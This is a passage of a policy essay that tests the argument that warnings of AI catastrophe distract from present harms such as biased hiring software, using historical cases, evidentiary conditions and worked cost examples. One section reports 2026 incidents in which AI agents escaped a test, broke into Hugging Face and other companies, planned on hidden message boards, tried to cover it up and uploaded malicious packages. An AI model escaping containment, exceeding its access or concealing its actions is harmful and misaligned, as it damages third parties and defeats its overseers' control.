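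The opportunists also succeeded where they wrote the principle into law. EPA's rule lasted less than a month, but the Data Quality Act is still in force, and the 2025 order directs agencies to follow its procedures when they correct scientific information. Few people outside Washington have heard of the act. It passed as a few paragraphs in a large spending law, and journal editors had no well-publicised proposal to respond to.

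The sincere supporters reclaimed their arguments by spelling out what it would take to act on them fully. Ioannidis took open data to mean paying to make future research open. The journal editors insisted that openness was no reason to throw away older studies, and the ventilation engineers explained which dangers fresh air could not remove. They all had authority on the subject and no product to protect, which helped. Their success was limited. The editors kept the principle of open data respectable among scientists, but it was a procedural mistake and a change of president that defeated the rule.

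The tyre case is the only one of the three in which someone could make the argument's user apply it consistently. The European Communities had a legal right to complain and could eventually have retaliated against Brazilian exports. Nobody had similar power over the tobacco companies, which could recommend ventilation in one country and oppose a workplace air rule in another.

A demand for consistency can backfire. Brazil, for example, could have complied by allowing in retreaded tires from every country. Similarly, a company caught promoting rules on present harms while opposing them may stop mentioning those harms, which would end the hypocrisy without protecting anybody.

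A legislator can use the Appellate Body's question without a tribunal. If an AI company that wants present harms addressed first opposes a bill on biased software, she can ask whether its objection relates to preventing that harm. The warning that AB 2930 might delay emergency treatment was at least about people's welfare. An objection to the cost of compliance may be fair, but it would not explain why a company that puts preventing discrimination first should want the bill to fail.

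### Why these cases cannot show how common misuse is

All three cases are well known because someone exposed the misuse. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release their papers, and the European Communities had a commercial reason to take Brazil to the WTO. EPA's rule threatened a large group of people who edit journals and could argue publicly against it. A company that asks for better ventilation and then installs it is unlikely to become a case study.

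Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies and governments have borrowed 1,000 well-founded arguments in the past forty years. Three exposed cases could turn up whether they misused five of those arguments or 500. Adding more famous scandals wouldn't show how common misuse is, because the list would still leave out honest uses and undiscovered misuse.

The cases may also make misuse seem to end better than it does. A selective use that succeeded without a leaked memo or a complaint would look to outsiders like an ordinary policy decision. As with SB 1047, anyone estimating how common misuse is would have to start with everyone who used the argument.

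## What defenders of the distraction argument would need to show

A legislator who finds the distraction argument persuasive still has to worry about who else will act on it. Its defenders can't choose their allies, but they could give her enough evidence to rely on the argument anyway. They would have to meet five conditions:

1. Displacement happens in institutions, such as legislatures, regulators and foundations.
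2. A named present-harm rule gains when legislators drop a frontier rule.
3. The ranking of present harms above catastrophic risk survives the evidence of 2026.
4. The argument keeps its support without the endorsers who have a stake in it.
5. Defenders state both halves of the policy conclusion and disown uses that drop the second half.

### Displacement in an institution

A defender would have to find an institution with limited time for AI and show that it did less about problems such as biased hiring software because it spent time on extinction risk. The 2023 summit in Britain is the best example of such displacement so far, but it is only suggestive.

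The US Congress in September 2026 is a promising place to look for evidence. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes a magazine report about Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he went to Washington to meet one representative after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, about six came through the room with questions such as "How much time do we have?" If some of them skipped a briefing on chatbots and children to be there, talk of extinction displaced work on a present harm, but not if they only skipped something like a call to a donor.

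Polling in the same post suggests that voters, at least, were worried about both. About 64 per cent thought AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival, and 80 per cent thought it was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years. AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues.

The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* restates the distraction argument in response to the September alarm, saying that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are doing with it. It also welcomes the alarm for making lawmakers talk more seriously about regulation, and mentions a flurry of action by states and cities. Both points can be true if the new action leaves out present harms, which could be checked by sorting the bills according to whether they address those harms.

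Emily Bender's complaint is more about which people are heard than which subjects are covered. She told Prospect that she was troubled by "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and the magazine adds that critics of the industry are either ignored or put in a "sceptics box". Researchers could test this by counting how often broadcasters invited people who study discrimination in the weeks before and after Coxon's announcement on 8 September. Defenders will not have met the condition until someone does that kind of counting.

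### A present-harm rule that gains

To show that resources transferred, a defender would have to name a bill that received them. Suppose a legislature drops a frontier bill in May and passes a bill on hiring software in June. The defender would have to show that the hiring bill gained something from the change, such as a committee slot, several votes or money for enforcement. If the hiring bill already had enough votes in April, nothing transferred. Useful evidence would include statements from legislators who switched their effort and a comparison with a similar legislature that kept its frontier bill.

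The evidence from California gives defenders of the argument little support. Newsom signed laws on election deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, but the legislature had already passed them, so the veto can't have helped them pass. After SB 1047 was defeated, CalChamber still opposed the next year's bill on automated decisions.

Progress on present harms can also come without giving up rules on frontier AI, as it did in August 2026, when prosecutors from 47 states settled with Meta over accusations that the company had deliberately designed addictive products that it knew harmed children. Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12 billion and change its design for underage users. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the programme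 that fines after the harm are not enough and that companies need "rules of the road". Her point supports the second half of the distraction argument, but it gives no reason to think the first half would bring those rules closer.

Transfer is the condition that matters most to a legislator's vote, and defenders are furthest from meeting it.

### The ranking after the break-ins of 2026

In November 2025 El Louadi set out the ranking in a table. He classed job losses, biased systems and concentrated power as "observable" risks. He classed misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people that pursues goals they don't share, as "speculative" and at least five to ten years away, and listed its current impact as "None observed". He argued that such a long absence of evidence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism".

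Anyone who treats a lack of incidents as evidence against a danger must also accept incidents as evidence for it. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes several. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Agents in a group of about 1,200 had planned the attack on secret message boards and then tried to cover it up. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had broken into four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had broken into one. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had also uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code repository used across the software industry, and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached the site but called their actions "benign".

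People who have studied the incidents disagree about what they mean. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers OpenAI brought in to investigate, wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, compares most of the worrying incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes. Such tests wreck many dummies but are weak evidence of how safe the finished car will be. The comparison is fair for what happens inside a test, but it fits the Hugging Face attack less well because the target was a real company that had not agreed to take part.

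Two long-standing sceptics of environmental apocalypse wrote Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but they are still concerned because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

How far the break-ins should change the ranking depends on how surprising they would be if AI were not heading for catastrophe. Take a legislator who gave catastrophe a 2 per cent chance, and suppose, with invented numbers, that break-ins like these had an 80 per cent chance of happening by now if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. The break-ins then double her odds, and her estimate rises to about 4 per cent. If Hanania persuades her that tests without safeguards would probably have produced break-ins anyway, she might raise the 40 per cent to 60, and her estimate then rises to less than 3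 per cent. In either case she could still rank present harms first, but if she did so only because catastrophe seemed too unlikely to bother with, she has to reconsider.

Some defenders don't base the ranking on probability. Prospect holds that the real answer to Coxon and Evan Hubinger is about how the industry frames the debate, not the numbers. In an interview with NDTV, Sara Hooker takes the opposite line. She asks why people are not "anchored to the evidence", and recalls that Sam Altman thought GPT-2, which now seems quaint, was too dangerous to release. A failed prediction is a good reason to discount later predictions by the same person. But the Hugging Face attack did happen, so anyone who asks for evidence has to weigh it.

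The break-ins by escaped agents are also hard to categorize. They had real victims, so they are present harms, but the rules that would prevent such harm are mostly frontier rules. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wants state and federal enforcers to hold AI executives accountable for the break-ins under existing laws. She also asks Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced AI. A defender who says that effort should go to harms happening now would have to include harm by escaped agents. Defenders can still rank present harms first after 2026, but only if they say which category the break-ins belong in.

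### Support without the interested endorsers

Without Meta, Chamber of Progress, Andreessen Horowitz and every founder of an AI company, the distraction argument would still have the support of AlgorithmWatch, Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna, Emily Bender and Melanie Mitchell. Zoe Lofgren made a similar complaint in Congress.

Some of the remaining supporters have worked together, so an outsider should not count them as independent witnesses. Hanna has worked with both Gebru and Bender, who co-authored a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. The same caution applies to their opponents. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that people in the AI laboratories believe their own warnings. He says this is no reason for others to believe them, since practically the whole AI safety community belongs to one movement, the Rationalists.

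Being free of industry money doesn't make a critic qualified either. Some of the commentators Johnston found attacking people who warn about AI had no known industry ties, including one who calls himself the "Health Ranger". Defenders meet this condition if they rest their case on what the independent critics have shown rather than on how many there are.

### Both halves in public

Most of the independent critics, including Hanna, Bender and Gebru, state both halves. The halves come apart when somebody else quotes them.

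Supporters of the distraction argument more rarely disown its opportunistic use. When the US Environmental Protection Agency borrowed the case for open data, journal editors publicly rejected the agency's version within weeks. Gebru and others have been just as blunt about executives who warn of extinction, but it is much harder to find a supporter of the distraction argument rebuking a trade association for using it against SB 1047. A short public statement would be enough: "We want the law on biased hiring passed, and we do not support anyone who cites us against safety rules while opposing that law." A critic who thinks the frontier rule is bad anyway could say so and still refuse to support anyone who cites the argument while opposing the hiring law.

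### A commitment that is costly to sign

Companies can state both halves too, at no cost, so a legislator needs something stronger from them. She could ask for a conditional commitment. Suppose a frontier bill and a bill on hiring software are before the same legislature, and an AI company says that discrimination should come first. She asks it to sign this:

> We oppose the frontier bill only if the hiring bill becomes law this session with its applicant notices and outside audits. If the hiring bill fails or loses either provision, we will support the frontier bill and ask our trade associations to do the same.

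Naming the provisions stops the company from counting an empty bill as a success, and the deadline stops it from waiting indefinitely for a better one. Mentioning the trade associations stops it from letting them oppose legislation on its behalf.

Some invented numbers show why an opportunistic user would refuse. Complying with the frontier rule would cost the company $10 million, and complying with the hiring rule $6 million. If it fights both bills, the frontier bill has a 40 per cent chance of passing and the hiring bill 20 per cent. Its expected cost is

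0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = $5.2 million

If it signs and keeps its word, the hiring bill's chance rises to 70 per cent. When the hiring bill passes, the company can go on fighting the frontier bill, which still has a 40 per cent chance. When the hiring bill fails, the company has to support the frontier bill, whose chance rises to 80 per cent. Its expected cost is now

0.7 × (6 + 0.4 × 10) + 0.3 × (0.8 × 10) = $9.4 million

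Signing costs $4.2 million more than fighting both bills, so a company that cares only about its own costs will not sign. But signing also makes the hiring bill 50 percentage points more likely to pass, so a company that wants applicants protected should sign if it values that protection at more than $8.4 million.

A refusal to sign is weaker evidence than a signature. The company's lawyers may dislike promises about bills that could change quickly, or the company may sincerely think the frontier bill is harmful whatever happens to the other one. If the second is true, its objection is to the frontier bill itself, and the legislator can ask it to argue that without bringing up discrimination. A signature proves little if everyone knows the frontier bill won't pass, because the company then risks almost nothing by signing.

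Companies can also break promises. A legislature can avoid relying on those promises by writing the condition into the frontier bill, so that the bill's duties begin on 1 January unless the hiring rule is in force by then. Once the bill has passed, even a company that dislikes all regulation has a reason to lobby for the hiring rule, because that rule would cost it $6 million and the frontier rule would cost it $10 million. This only works while the hiring rule is the cheaper of the two. If the hiring rule is in force in time, the frontier rule does not take effect, so the approach suits legislators who accept the ranking, but anyone who wants both rules should vote for both.

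Signing is weak evidence of sincerity when a researcher has nothing to lose from either rule. Her signature would still be useful, because a lobbyist who quoted her against the frontier bill would be quoting a sentence that also mentions the hiring bill.

### The companies that warn of catastrophe

People also cite motive against the other side. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril points out that tobacco companies met evidence of harm by calling for more research and that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disaster, whereas AI companies advertise a disaster that hasn't happened. He also notes that some executives called in March 2023 for a moratorium on new language models, and that none of them observed it. "Perhaps the moratorium's objective was something else", he writes.

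Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, imagines a fertiliser company that announces its product could kill millions and keeps shipping it by the truckload. From the political right, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026) argues that the regulation Anthropic's chief executive wants would depend on auditors and institutes with ties to Anthropic, its investors and his wife.

But "Anthropic profits from fear, so the fear is baseless" has the same gap as "Meta profits from delay, so there is no displacement".

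The motives proposed for the warnings also fit opposite outcomes. The Contrarian suggests that a slowdown might give companies time to raise profits before selling shares to the public. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that companies were stepping up the talk of doom because of their coming share sales, and were now using it as an excuse not to hold them. According to Hot Air, Anthropic had sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion by 1 December, and Hot Air described the warnings as a bid for favourable regulation. If greed explains the warnings equally well whether a company sells shares or delays the sale, neither event is evidence that greed is the explanation.

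A fairer test, which also applies to companies that say present harms come first, is to ask for a commitment that an insincere speaker would not want to make. Baker's demand that the companies shut down is too blunt, since a company that believed its rivals would carry on might think closing would make things worse. Such a company could promise to stop when named rivals stop, under inspection. Anthropic could answer Hot Air by accepting evaluators it has never funded and who have no family ties to its staff. Amodei says the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. The delay was probably a sacrifice, but outsiders can't tell when training would otherwise have begun.

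Khan accuses Amodei of asking for little more than self-policing and an exemption from antitrust law, but Amodei's proposals of 30 November went further. According to Hot Air's summary, they would require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties and let the government block a model's training or release. Supporting a binding rule on oneself is better evidence of sincerity than issuing a warning, though a large company may still hope the rule will hurt smaller rivals more.

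Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that has campaigned against AI in surveillance and warfare, showed in September how to distrust a source and still take its claim seriously. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, says that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should take seriously that the technology is dangerous. She wants strict regulation that both holds companies accountable for harm already done and prevents future harm, without entrenching the largest companies. She also wants lawmakers to hear from independent experts and the communities most affected. Greer uses her distrust to decide who should check the claim and who should write the rules, not to dismiss the claim.

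### Alexander's three tests

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) gives three replies to people who think the warnings are a corporate trick: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Each reply can serve as a test of the distraction argument.

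**Do unaffiliated experts agree?** Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. The sample is too broad for Karpf's point about a single movement to explain these results. Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton, but he worked at Google until 2023, so he is an example of someone who gave up an affiliation.

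The distraction argument passes in part, because independent researchers hold it and companies didn't invent it. But no survey of similar size shows that most experts believe in displacement, and AI researchers would be the wrong people to ask, since knowing how to train a model doesn't help anyone know how a legislature spends its time. Hoes and Gilardi studied displacement among readers and found no consistent evidence of it.

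One test is whether AI executives warned about the risk before they stood to gain from doing so. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. Gebru, a critic of Elon Musk's position, told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. She said he answered that AI, unlike climate change, could kill every human.

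Her story also helps her own side, because it shows that she was disputing his priorities years before any frontier rule existed. She was then contrasting extinction with climate change rather than discrimination, so her argument was a precursor to the distraction argument. The companies' record is weaker, because Nick Clegg and Todd O'Boyle both made the argument when governments were already discussing new rules. They may have believed it for years, but neither has a record comparable to Amodei's from 2013.

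The test is limited for both sides, because a person can hold a belief for ten years and still choose the most profitable moment to stress it. Kayser-Bril thinks it less likely that executives met in secret than that they "saw the power" of the extinction story and pushed ahead. Alexander's dates are good evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger, but poor evidence against this milder suspicion.

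Warning of extinction looks like a bad scheme for a company, although Big Technology notes that individual whistleblowers may gain book deals and podcast appearances. Thezvi adds that laboratories discourage their staff from discussing the risk, so the most worried have to resign to talk about it. That counts somewhat against the idea that the warnings are a marketing campaign, though a company running one might also want its chief executive to control the message.

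The distraction argument fails this test outright, because it would be a clever scheme for a company. A letter making the argument can help defeat a frontier bill, and it makes the sender sound concerned about discrimination. This doesn't show that any particular company is scheming, but nobody can defend O'Boyle the way Alexander defends Amodei, by saying that a schemer would have chosen something better.

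The scheme's one risk is that a company that tells everyone to look at present harms may draw attention to its own products. Three years after Clegg's remarks, his former employer agreed to its settlement over harm to children. He didn't cause the lawsuits, but they show how expensive the call to focus on present harms can be for a company when officials act on it.

### Answering for strangers

A sincere critic could object that she studies biased software, has never met a lobbyist, and shouldn't have to answer for what Chamber of Progress does with her ideas.

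A defender of the distraction argument is right that she isn't to blame when strangers use it opportunistically, and that their doing so can't make her claims false. But most of the conditions don't depend on what strangers do. Displacement, transfer and the ranking are parts of her own argument, and she would need evidence for them even if no company had ever heard of it. Only two conditions arise from strangers' use of the argument: that she not rely on their support, and that she say publicly what she wants passed. She can be expected to take these precautions against misuse even though she isn't to blame for it.

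The request should also be proportionate. A small institute can't follow every hearing in fifty states, and its silence about a particular letter does not mean it approves. One standing statement that is easy to find and quote is enough. People who campaign on catastrophic risk should make a similar statement when a company uses their warnings to ask for self-regulation.

### Whether any argument could pass

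A standard like this depends on what happens when opportunistic users act on an argument. Another objection is that it would disqualify every argument, since all arguments have such users, but that would follow only if the standard required an argument to have none.

Suppose doctors want lead taken out of petrol, and a firm that makes a lead-free additive joins them purely for the money. If the firm's lobbying succeeds, the doctors get what they wanted. The firm's greed does no harm because the doctors are asking for only one thing. The distraction argument has two parts, cancelling one rule and creating another, and a company can lobby for the first without the second.

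Companies can also use arguments for frontier rules selectively. A large developer might support testing duties that its rivals can't afford and then lobby to remove the independent auditors who would inspect its own models. Legislators should ask it to accept both the testing duties and the auditors, just as they should ask a company that wants discrimination addressed first to accept the hiring bill, without treating either company's argument as disqualified.
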